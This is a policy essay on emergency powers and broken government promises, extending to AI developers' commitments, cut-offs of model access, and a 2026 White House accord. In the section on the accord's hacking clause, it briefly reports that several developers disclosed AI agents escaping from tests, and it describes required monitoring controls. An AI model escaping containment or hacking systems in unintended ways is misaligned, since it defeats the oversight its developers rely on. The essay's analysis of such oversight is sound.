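The Enabling Act was passed under coercion, so it is not an ordinary case of misplaced trust. The Nazis kept all 81 Communists and 26 Social Democrats out of the vote and stationed paramilitaries in the chamber, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. Many deputies who voted yes were probably frightened. The Act passed by 444 votes to 94, and 444 would still have been just over two-thirds of the votes if the 107 missing deputies had all voted no. Hitler needed other parties to vote for the Act, and his assurances gave them a defensible reason to do so.

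### India's Maintenance of Internal Security Act

In 1971, while war in East Pakistan drove millions of refugees into India, Indira Gandhi's government asked parliament for the power to detain people without trial. Opposition members feared that they would be detained. On 17 June, K. C. Pant, a minister of state for home affairs, told the lower house that official statistics on an earlier detention law showed that nobody had been held "merely because of his political" affiliation (Lok Sabha, 1971). Two members had asked him for an assurance, and he told them this would remain the government's approach.

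Pant was promising to continue a record that members immediately disputed. One called out that there were hundreds of cases, and another said that a state government had misused the earlier law against a regional protest movement. The word "merely" would also let a minister detain an opponent for his affiliation combined with some other reason. And since the assurance was only spoken, a later minister could drop it without asking parliament.

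Pant's second assurance was that the bill would not take away the High Courts' power to issue writs of habeas corpus, which make the government justify a detention to a judge. But he added that it was "an entirely different matter" whether a petition would succeed, because judges would not ordinarily free someone if officials had followed the law.

Atal Bihari Vajpayee, an opposition leader and future prime minister, replied in the Lok Sabha (1971) the next day that officials would use the law against political opponents and dissenters. He also pointed out that parliament had passed the old detention law for one year and then extended it for three years at a time, whereas the new bill had no expiry date, so ministers would never have to come back and defend it. In the upper house, even a supporter of the bill, Akbar Ali Khan, asked for a limit of one, two or three years (Rajya Sabha, *The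 Maintenance of Internal Security Bill, 1971*, 1971). The bill became law that summer, and people soon called it MISA.

Pant's assurance failed four years later. On 12 June 1975 a court convicted Gandhi of breaking election law in her 1971 campaign, and her opponents demanded that she resign. On the night of 25 June the president declared a state of emergency on her advice, and the police began arresting opposition leaders. Vajpayee was one of them, according to a factsheet from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau.

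The home minister, K. Brahmananda Reddy, soon offered parliament a justification. In the Lok Sabha's *Maintenance of Internal Security (Second Amendment) Bill* (1975), he blamed certain political parties for activities that had injected hatred and violence into public life. By his account, the government was detaining people for what they did and had kept its promise. But the central government's own messages undermine this defence. In one, which a minister later described to the Lok Sabha (1977), it advised the states to consider detaining all "influential and active elements" of the Jana Sangh, Vajpayee's party, and of the RSS, an allied Hindu nationalist organisation. This singled people out by their organisation and their importance in it, whether or not they had done anything violent.

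The commission of inquiry into the Emergency, led by the former chief justice J. C. Shah, counted nearly 35,000 people in preventive detention. Pant had told parliament that 3,600 people were detained in a year under the earlier law, so the rate was now more than five times as high. Including arrests under other emergency rules, the commission's total was about 111,000 over 21 months, according to Republic World (2023). The information minister reported in the Lok Sabha's *Arrest of Journalists under MISA and DIR during Emergency* (1977) that the detainees under MISA included 110 journalists.

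These totals overstate the number of people held for their politics. The Pioneer's *1975*, an opinion article, quotes a government count from February 1977 of 6,330 detainees under MISA who belonged to banned organisations or political parties. That count may cover only some of the people held over the whole period, so dividing it by 35,000 wouldn't reliably give the share held for their politics. But the government also used the Act against alleged smugglers and other criminals, and not all of those detentions broke Pant's promise.

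The public knew about the arrests but not how many there were. A newspaper report of 1 July 1975, preserved in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, gave the government's figure as almost 900 and the opposition's as about 3,500 on the first day alone. Censorship then made the number hard for anyone to check. Detainees also lost an ordinary way to challenge their detention. The government had amended MISA to keep the grounds of detention from them, and in 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that they could not petition for habeas corpus while the Emergency lasted.

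The full numbers emerged only because Gandhi called an election in 1977 and lost. Her successors appointed the Shah Commission, and Delhi's former lieutenant governor testified that Gandhi had decided on the first arrests at a meeting in her home. Some of the evidence was missing even though a hostile government now controlled the files. Ministers told parliament that year that the police had arrested important leaders before any formal instruction went out, and that there was no record of orders given orally or by telephone.

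India's parliament repealed MISA on 3 August 1978 with *The Maintenance of Internal Security (Repeal) Act, 1978* (1978). It also amended the constitution that year so that a government could no longer declare an emergency over "internal disturbance", only over war, external aggression or armed rebellion. But Gandhi returned to office in January 1980, and by the end of that year parliament had restored detention without trial through the National Security Act, which remains in force.

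### France's climate activists

On 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law that let the interior minister confine people to their homes without a judge's approval. Paris was due to host the United Nations climate summit two weeks later. The interior minister placed at least 24 climate activists under house arrest until the summit ended, saying they might join violent protests.

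Critics often describe this as a broken promise to use the powers only against terrorists. The closest thing to such a promise is France's notice to the Council of Europe on 24 November that it would depart from some of its human rights obligations. In it, France said that emergency measures appeared necessary to prevent further terrorist attacks, but it did not rule out using the powers for other purposes. Parliament had already amended the law on 20 November to cover anyone whose behaviour gave serious reason to think that he or she threatened "security and public order", with no mention of terrorism.

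So France didn't break an assurance, though it may well have misused its powers. The government argued that some of the activists had been violent at earlier protests and that the police could not manage riots while hunting terrorists. This argument wasn't absurd two weeks after a massacre, but it would justify confining almost any protester, because every demonstration takes up police time.

The activists' lawyers made the orders public within days and went to court. On 11 December the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld the orders it reviewed. It held that the danger a person posed did not have to be connected to the danger that had caused the emergency. The government then used the emergency against other protests. Amnesty International, in *A Right Not a Threat* (2017), counted 155 bans on public assemblies over about 18 months, and 639 orders that kept particular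 people away from protests. Most of those orders concerned demonstrations against a change to labour law.

France changed its law late, but the changes addressed the actual defect. In June 2017 the Constitutional Council struck down the power behind many of the orders against protesters. The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, and the law that replaced it lets officials restrict a person's movements "for the sole purpose" of preventing terrorism. If Congress wrote similar words into a shutdown power over AI, a company could challenge an order on the ground that it served some other purpose, which the activists could not do under the 1955 law.

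### TraceTogether and COVIDSafe

Singapore and Australia come close to a controlled comparison. In early 2020, both governments asked people to install an app that recorded which other phones had been nearby, so that health officials could warn anyone who had met an infected person. Both promised to use the data only for that purpose. Singapore backed its promise with ministers' statements and the app's privacy policy, while Australia passed a law that made misusing the data a crime.

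Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of Singapore's digital services, said on 8 June 2020 that the data from TraceTogether was "purely for contact tracing. Period." This was already wrong, because the police had sought TraceTogether data in a murder investigation that May. They used a section of the Criminal Procedure Code that lets them demand any information they need for a case.

The public learned of this on 4 January 2021, when a member of parliament asked whether the police could use the data and a junior home affairs minister said they could. Nearly 80 per cent of residents had joined the programme by then. Balakrishnan told parliament the next day that he had not thought of the Criminal Procedure Code when he made his promise. He later said a member of the public had raised the problem with him at the end of October, so the government took about two months to correct a statement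 it had reason to think was false.

The police were investigating a murder, so this broke the assurance but was not misuse. They got around the promise by using a different legal power, the Criminal Procedure Code. Balakrishnan also lacked the authority to bind them, because he ran the app, not the police, and could not suspend the code.

In February 2021 Singapore's parliament passed a law that limited police use of contact-tracing data to investigations of seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Officials who misused the data could go to prison for up to two years. The law was enforceable, but its limits were weaker than the government's original promise.

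Australia legislated much earlier. Its app, COVIDSafe, launched on 26 April 2020, and parliament passed the *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020* on 14 May. Anyone who collected, used or disclosed the app's data for an unauthorised purpose faced up to five years in prison. It was also a crime to make someone, such as an employee, install the app. Most importantly, the Act overrode any other Australian law that would have allowed what it prohibited. Australian police therefore could not obtain the data under a general power to demand evidence, as the Singaporean police had done.

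The Australian government largely kept its promise. In late 2020 the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who oversees the country's spy agencies, reported that some agencies had picked up COVIDSafe data incidentally while lawfully collecting other material. The Inspector-General found no evidence that they had decrypted, accessed or used it. The government shut the app down in August 2022.

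The statute may not deserve all the credit, because COVIDSafe barely worked. By the government's own account, it had identified only two infected people and 17 close contacts whom health workers hadn't already found by other means. Such poor data was not much use to the police either, so Australia may have kept its promise because it had little to gain by breaking it.

Western Australia's experience helps to answer this objection. In late 2020 the state introduced SafeWA, an app for checking in at shops and venues, and told residents that the records were for contact tracing. No statute like the federal one protected the records. After a gang leader's murder that December, the police used ordinary evidence orders to obtain check-in records from the health department. When ministers found out, they asked the police to stop, but the police declined because the orders were lawful. The state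 parliament banned the practice in June 2021. So Australian police did take tracing data during the same pandemic, when the data was useful and protected only by a promise with no law behind it.

A statutory ban doesn't always work, however. German federal law reserved pandemic contact data for tracing infections, but in late 2021 police and prosecutors in Mainz wanted witnesses to a man's fatal fall outside a restaurant. The local health office obtained guests' details from the check-in app Luca by pretending there had been an infection, and investigators contacted 21 people. Journalists exposed this in January 2022, and the prosecutors admitted that they had acted without a legal basis and apologised. The ban didn't prevent the breach, but it made the breach easier to establish because the law gave investigators no other power to cite.

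### A promise kept after a war

Governments have kept some assurances despite much greater temptation to break them than in the case of COVIDSafe. During the Second World War, the British parliament postponed the general election that was due by 1940, one year at a time. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons in October 1944 that it would be wrong to prolong that parliament beyond the end of the war with Germany. The power to postpone elections gave his government an unusually direct way to weaken its opponents.

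When Germany surrendered in May 1945, Churchill wavered and proposed to the Labour Party that their coalition continue until the defeat of Japan, which many people expected to take another year or more. Labour refused, and Churchill called an election for July, which he lost heavily. His sense of what was proper no doubt mattered, but he also needed his main rivals' agreement to continue the coalition, and another Act of Parliament for every further delay to the election.

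### What the statistics add

A handful of cases can't show how often governments abuse emergency powers. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney looked for a general pattern by comparing years with and without a state of emergency in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to decline during a state of emergency.

That is a large increase relative to the risk without an emergency, not a 75 per cent chance that an emergency will damage democracy. If, for illustration, a democracy without an emergency had a 4 per cent chance of declining in a given year, a 75 per cent increase would raise the chance to 7 per cent, and 93 per cent of emergency years would pass without a measurable decline. A country that kept renewing its emergency for ten years, however, would face about an even chance of decline.

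It is hard to tell how much of the increase the emergencies caused. Governments declare them during wars, coups, riots and terrorist campaigns, which can damage a democracy even without emergency law. Statisticians can adjust for these events only to the extent that someone has measured them. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts may also declare an emergency because it is convenient, and might have found another way to do so if the constitution had contained no emergency powers. This possibility offers little reassurance to anyone deciding whether to grant such powers, because it means that the leaders most eager to use them are the ones with bad intentions.

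About nine in ten constitutions now contain emergency provisions. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt scored these provisions on how easily the executive can declare an emergency and how much power it gains by doing so. *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022) tests whether giving the executive more power helps governments cope with natural disasters. The more power a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in a disaster of a given severity, and this link was stronger where an emergency was easier to declare.

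Natural disasters are useful to study because an earthquake strikes regardless of what the government intends. This removes one of the main problems with comparing years of emergency and years of calm. But countries that give their presidents sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals, weaker building codes or more corrupt officials, and any of these would raise the death toll. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power, but they infer this from data on deaths and constitutional clauses, which don't record governments' motives.

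Their earlier article *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020) is more relevant to misuse. It found that terrorist attacks make governments more likely to declare emergencies and that repression generally increases afterwards. Governments were less likely to declare an emergency in an election year, perhaps because they expected voters to dislike it. This is only mildly reassuring for an opposition party that fears a shutdown order in October, because the finding concerns nationwide emergencies, which every voter notices. Suspending one campaign's AI account would attract far less attention.

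The COVID-19 pandemic allowed another comparison because nearly every government faced the same danger at once. Amanda Edgell and colleagues examined 144 countries in *Pandemic Backsliding* (2021) and found no sign that governments which violated more democratic standards had lower death rates from the disease. If that is right, the danger did not require most of the violations. A government that cuts off a critic's AI system during an emergency should have to explain how that step reduces the danger.

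### Why famous cases mislead

The best-known examples exaggerate how often governments break their promises, because a broken promise produces arrests, court cases and books, while a kept one usually produces nothing to write about. Suppose governments make 100 promises about emergency powers and break 10, and historians write about eight of the broken promises and four of the 90 kept ones. A reader who finds these 12 cases will see a breach rate of two-thirds, when the true rate is one in ten.

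Secrecy, however, can make the rate of broken promises look lower than it is. The American government collected telephone records for years under an undisclosed interpretation of the word "relevant", and an outside observer at the time would have counted its assurances as kept. The Singaporean breach could have gone unnoticed for much longer if nobody had asked the right question in parliament. If governments secretly broke another 10 of the 100 promises, the true rate would be one in five.

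Even an accurate rate could be the wrong number to use, because it would include promises that no government had a strong reason to break. If governments were seriously tempted to break only 30 of the 100 promises, and all 10 known breaches were among those 30, then tempted governments broke one promise in three. An opposition party should care more about that figure than about the overall rate.

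Nobody can yet fill in these numbers, because no published dataset appears to track specific promises about how a government would use an emergency power. Lührmann and Rooney recorded emergencies and changes in democracy, and Bjørnskov and Voigt recorded constitutional powers. Studies of constitutional compliance compare governments' conduct with the rights in their constitutions, which are only one kind of assurance.

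Researchers could build a dataset of such promises. They would have to list each promise when a government makes it, so that they don't miss the ones that are kept. For each, they would record its form and exact words, whether the government later had a strong reason to break it, and the dates of any breach and its discovery. The hardest part would be judging how strong the reason was, since two researchers could easily disagree about how much Australian detectives wanted COVIDSafe's data. But even a few hundred roughly coded promises would let people compare ministers' statements with criminal statutes using evidence from more than a handful of pandemic apps.

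### The cases side by side

The delay in the table is the time from the promise to the first known use of the powers that went beyond it. France's delay is counted from the declaration of the emergency because there was no clear promise.

| Case | Promise and its form | Use of the power | Delay | How it came out | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933 | Limited use and protection for other institutions, in a speech and partly in the Act | Took over the states, banned other parties, merged the presidency with the chancellorship | Eight days | The government published its laws | The Allies repealed the Act in 1945 |
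| India, 1971 | No detention merely for political affiliation, in a minister's statement to parliament | Detained opposition leaders, party members and journalists | Four years | Arrests were visible, but the scale emerged after a change of government | Repeal in 1978, then a new detention law in 1980 |
| France, 2015 | No clear promise, only a stated purpose of preventing terrorism | Confined climate activists to their homes | About two weeks | The activists went to court | A 2017 law limited to preventing terrorism |
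| Singapore, 2020 | Data for contact tracing only, in ministers' statements and a privacy policy | Police sought data in a murder case | None, as the police acted before the minister's June statement | A question in parliament | A 2021 law allowing access for seven categories of crime |
| Western Australia, 2020 | Check-in data for contact tracing, in public assurances | Police obtained records in a murder case | Months at most | Ministers disclosed it when they proposed a ban | A statutory ban in June 2021 |
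| Australia's COVIDSafe, 2020 | Data for contact tracing only, in a criminal statute that overrode other laws | Agencies collected some data incidentally, with no evidence of use | No known breach | An independent inspector reported on it | None needed |
| Britain, 1944 | No further delay to elections after Germany's defeat, in a statement to parliament | None, though Churchill sought to continue the coalition | No breach | Not applicable | None needed |

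## How AI developers have kept their promises

AI companies' general record of keeping written promises doesn't show whether they have used their control over access against competitors or critics. A company could test its models exactly as it promised the White House and still cut off a rival's product.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting unreleased model weights from theft. The White House set no penalties for breaking them and appointed nobody to check whether the companies complied.

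*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately assigned all 480 scores, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two had disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, partly because the commitments were so vague. For instance, it is hard to say what a company must do to keep a promise of "advancing privacy".

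The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, while Apple met only four. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared safety information with the government. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, but they had good reason to publicise that anyway.

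A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. Other scores were generous. Companies that made no audio or visual models automatically passed the indicators on labelling AI-generated sound and pictures, and Meta earned the point for protecting children even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also can't show how many companies would have done the same without promising anything.

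These results describe the companies in 2024. A newer scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, gave none of the eight developers it graded more than a C+. But the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, was grading safety practices in general, so a company could get a poor grade without having broken a promise.

None of the eight commitments limits when a company may cut off a customer, so an opposition party cannot use OpenAI's score of 83 per cent to judge whether OpenAI would keep the party's account open during an election.

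### Google and Anthropic rewrite their pledges

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. The principles included a list of things Google would not build, such as surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms, and weapons. On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without the list.

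Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI. They wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. Google still promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but a weapon could meet both conditions. Google had warned in 2018 that the list might change as it gained experience.

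In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic made a more demanding promise to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safety measures in place. It replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped and careless ones continued. It promised to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

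Anthropic's argument is serious, but the company could have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. A pause hurts a developer most when competitors are close behind, and Anthropic has now excused itself from pausing in that situation. Its defenders can reply that it had hoped other developers and governments would adopt similar rules, and that it would have been dishonest to keep a promise on its website that it no longer meant to honour.

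Both companies changed their promises openly, which at least let employees and customers respond. A customer who relies on a company policy could ask for a contract under which any change takes effect only six months after the company publishes it. An opposition party would then know in May which rules would apply in November.

### When a competitor buys the customer

In spring 2025, news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool gave programmers access to Anthropic's Claude models, for about $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told a TechCrunch conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He added that Anthropic was short of computing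 power and wanted to reserve it for long-term customers.

OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the company, and Windsurf's users soon had Claude again. The shortage of computing power may have been real, but the quick return of access suggests that who was buying Windsurf mattered more.

Anthropic's standard terms barred customers from using Claude to build competing AI services, but did not commit Anthropic to keep supplying a customer that a competitor wanted to buy. Windsurf's own contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic owed it more notice before cutting its access to Claude. A minister who cut off an opposition party in this way would plainly be misusing power, but for a company this was an ordinary commercial decision. American law rarely forces a business to supply its competitors.

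In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, Wired reported. It cited a breach of its terms, saying that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude's coding tool before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI answered that developers routinely test each other's models. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

A year later, OpenAI was the supplier. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any future models before then. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Twitter, under Musk's ownership, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had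 admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

OpenAI had a better case for cutting off Cursor than Anthropic had for cutting off Windsurf. OpenAI's contract with Cursor expressly allowed it to cancel within a limited period after a change of owner, and it gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract provided. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026).

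But OpenAI also had something to gain, because it sells a competing coding tool called Codex. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concluded that the decision made access to models "a competitive instrument". Anthropic also competes with xAI but chose to keep supplying Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). Anthropic's choice doesn't show that OpenAI's worries were invented, because Anthropic reportedly rents computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month and so had its own reason to stay on good terms.

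*The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, complaining that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He didn't point to any written promise of neutrality. The closest public text is probably OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which it promised to avoid enabling uses of advanced AI that "unduly concentrate power", but that phrase would give Cursor very little basis for a legal claim.

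The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline in November, and on 2 December announced a new agreement that keeps its models in Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. The agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Neither company has explained what these protections are. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's suggestion that OpenAI wanted the revenue before it sold shares to the public, but this is unconfirmed.

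OpenAI got new terms by threatening to withdraw its models. The Commerce Department had got concessions from Anthropic in a similar way in June, while Fable 5 was offline. A customer may give in before the deadline, so a list of completed cut-offs would understate how much a company can gain from the power to withdraw its models.

There is much less evidence about how AI developers treat critics. There appears to be no well-documented public case of a leading developer cutting off a customer for criticising it, though a person who lost a single account would have trouble proving why. The closest precedent is from Twitter, now part of SpaceX. On 6 November 2022, shortly after buying the company, Musk wrote that his commitment to free speech extended to not banning an account that tracked his private jet.

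Twitter suspended that account 38 days later and introduced a rule against sharing people's live locations. Musk said a stalker had followed a car carrying his young son. The company then suspended several journalists who had covered the dispute. Musk may well have been frightened for his son, but he had already called the account a safety risk in the post promising to leave it alone.

### Promises not to use the switch

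Some customers fear losing service enough to ask for a promise in advance. In early 2025, European governments had begun to worry that President Trump might use American technology companies against them. On 30 April, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published commitments to Europe. Microsoft would promptly and vigorously contest, in court if necessary, any government's order to suspend its cloud operations there. It would write this commitment into its contracts with European governments. It would also keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could run the services if Microsoft had to stop.

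Smith promised to fight an order in court, but he did not promise to disobey one. If Microsoft lost, it would have to comply, and it might have to comply while the case continued. The code in Switzerland may therefore be more useful than the promise to sue, because partners could use it even after Microsoft had lost.

Two weeks later, a dispute over one email account showed how much the promise left out. In February, Trump had imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection.

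Both accounts can be true, because the court kept its service while Khan lost his email account. This wasn't necessarily a breach, since Khan may have lost the account before Smith made the promise. Smith also promised to contest the suspension of "cloud operations in Europe", which arguably doesn't cover one man's mailbox. A customer who fears that individuals will be singled out needs a promise that mentions individual accounts. The court seems to have decided to rely less on Microsoft, since Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source German alternative.

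An unconditional promise would have a drawback, however. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services used by an Israeli military intelligence unit, after the Guardian reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. If Microsoft had promised never to cut off a government customer, it would have had to let the unit keep using those services or break the promise.

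In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, over suspected hidden access to its H20 chips. Some members of the US Congress, meanwhile, wanted chips that could report their location. In August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

If Reber is right that Nvidia's chips contain no hidden switch, that is a stronger safeguard than a promise of restraint, because nobody can misuse a switch that doesn't exist. But a buyer can't easily confirm that a chip with billions of transistors has no hidden functions, and Nvidia had a reason to deny them because it had a large Chinese market to protect. Reber was also describing Nvidia's existing chips, and he could not promise what Congress would require of later ones.

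On 9 March 2025, Elon Musk wrote that Ukraine's entire front line would collapse if he turned off Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. After an outcry, he promised that "Starlink will never turn off its terminals", however much he disagreed with policy on Ukraine, and that he would never use the service as a bargaining chip.

Four months later, Reuters reported that Musk had already done something very similar. According to three people familiar with the order, he told an engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas that included part of the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. At least 100 terminals went offline, and soldiers lost contact with their drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

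People often confuse this with another episode from that September, when Musk refused to switch on coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had switched off coverage there to stop the attack, but he later corrected this because coverage was already off. Musk said that agreeing to switch it on would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His 2025 promise wouldn't apply to such a refusal, because he promised only not to turn terminals off.

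If Musk gave the Kherson order, it didn't break his promise, which he made two and a half years later. The order is still the best available evidence of what he might do in a crisis, and a judge using the Othman factors would give it considerable weight. Ukraine hasn't had to rely entirely on his word since June 2023, when the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Starlink services there.

### The White House accord

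On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it has no enforcement mechanism.

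The companies accepted four duties. The table compares what would clearly break each one with what a company could dispute, using the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

| Duty | A clear breach | What a company could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models and ensure that they do not hack other systems "in unintended ways" | The company has no such controls | Whether the controls were "robust" |
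| An internal team that checks the controls and gets problems fixed | The company has no such team | Whether managers had "empowered" the team |
| Assessments by an independent external auditor or evaluator | The company hires nobody | Whether the auditor was independent and looked hard enough |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that problems are fixed | The board has no such committee | Whether its members were independent of the chief executive |

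The external auditor is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which relied on the companies' own accounts. But the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the companies did not promise to publish the findings. Wang and colleagues had recommended making future commitments publicly verifiable. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he could replace the committee's directors if they became troublesome.

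Trump also signed the accord, but all four duties fall on the companies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally welcomed the accord, objects that it does not specify when the government may intervene, which penalties the government may use, or whether a company that passes its audit is safe from further action. The president could have answered the last question in one sentence by promising not to restrict a model over a risk that an auditor had examined and cleared, unless his officials first published their reasons for disagreeing.

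The omission matters because officials have said they may use their other powers again. Emil Michael, vice-chair of the White House's task force on AI, has said the government would probably impose export controls on a company that does not "cooperate", according to a second Cato Institute article. A company that hears this may find it hard to refuse the next voluntary agreement. The article goes too far in claiming that a company cannot challenge such a decision in court, since the Fable 5 order led to a lawsuit within two weeks.

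The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, might be able to enforce the companies' side of the accord. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. The agency generally has to show that a company made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and important enough to affect what they did. Advertising an independent audit without ever hiring an auditor could meet that test.

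Some customers may never have heard of the accord, so a company could argue that it affected nobody's choices. That argument would be harder for Meta to make, because Zuckerberg posted that the accord "should give people more confidence" in the technology, and an FTC lawyer would quote him.

The FTC has used Section 5 against technology companies before. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid a $5 billion penalty for violating the order that followed. One weakness of Section 5 is that the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking an earlier order or rule. A company could also publicly withdraw from the accord, as Google and Anthropic withdrew their pledges, and the FTC would then have little basis for claiming that the company was misleading anyone.

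The clause on hacking could require a company only to run controls designed to prevent unintended hacking, or it could require those controls to succeed. Under the stricter reading, a developer breaches the clause whenever one of its AI agents escapes from a test. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents of roughly this kind before they signed, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If most signatories are likely to break a promise sooner or later, an official can choose which of them to punish.

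The FTC may not be the right agency to trust with that choice. Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has aligned it with the president's priorities, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers before the accord. The Cato Institute says the FTC also intends to act against AI companies whose products show ideological bias, on the theory that such bias deceives consumers. The FTC could therefore investigate a company because its chatbot displeased the White House, while officially citing a broken safety promise.

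The company could not bring its own deception claim against Trump, because Section 5 applies to businesses, not presidents, and he had promised nothing in the accord about how he would use his powers.

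## Expiry dates and renewal votes

Congress could add a sunset clause to an emergency power instead of asking a president to promise restraint. The clause ends the power on a set date unless somebody renews it. The July version of the *AI Kill Switch Act* has no sunset clause, so if it became law, members of Congress who thought a Secretary was misusing shutdown orders would have to repeal it. The president would probably veto the repeal, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everybody voted.

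If the power expired every two years, the Secretary would keep it only if both houses voted to renew it. A majority in either house could end it, so 218 representatives would be enough even if the president and every senator wanted to keep it.

An end date can apply to the law, the declaration of an emergency, or a single order. A law that expires in 2029 may still let a Secretary sign an order in 2028 that outlasts it, unless the order has an end date too.

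### The arithmetic of renewal

Suppose an order lasts 30 days, and the legislature renews it each time with probability *r*, whatever happened before. The order is certain to last the first 30 days, then lasts a second 30 days with probability *r*, a third with probability *r*², and so on. Its expected life is 30 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = 30/(1 − *r*) days.

| Chance of each renewal | Expected life | Chance that the order is still in force after a year |
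|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 days | About 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.9 | 300 days | 28% |
| 0.98 | 1,500 days | 78% |

A 30-day limit does little to shorten an emergency order if renewal is nearly automatic. Raising the chance of each renewal from 0.9 to 0.98 adds more than three years to the order's expected life.

Real renewal votes aren't independent, because mostly the same people cast them each time. A majority that approved an order in March will probably have the same members and party leaders in April. A member who votes to end the order also risks blame for the next attack, while few voters will punish her for allowing one more month.

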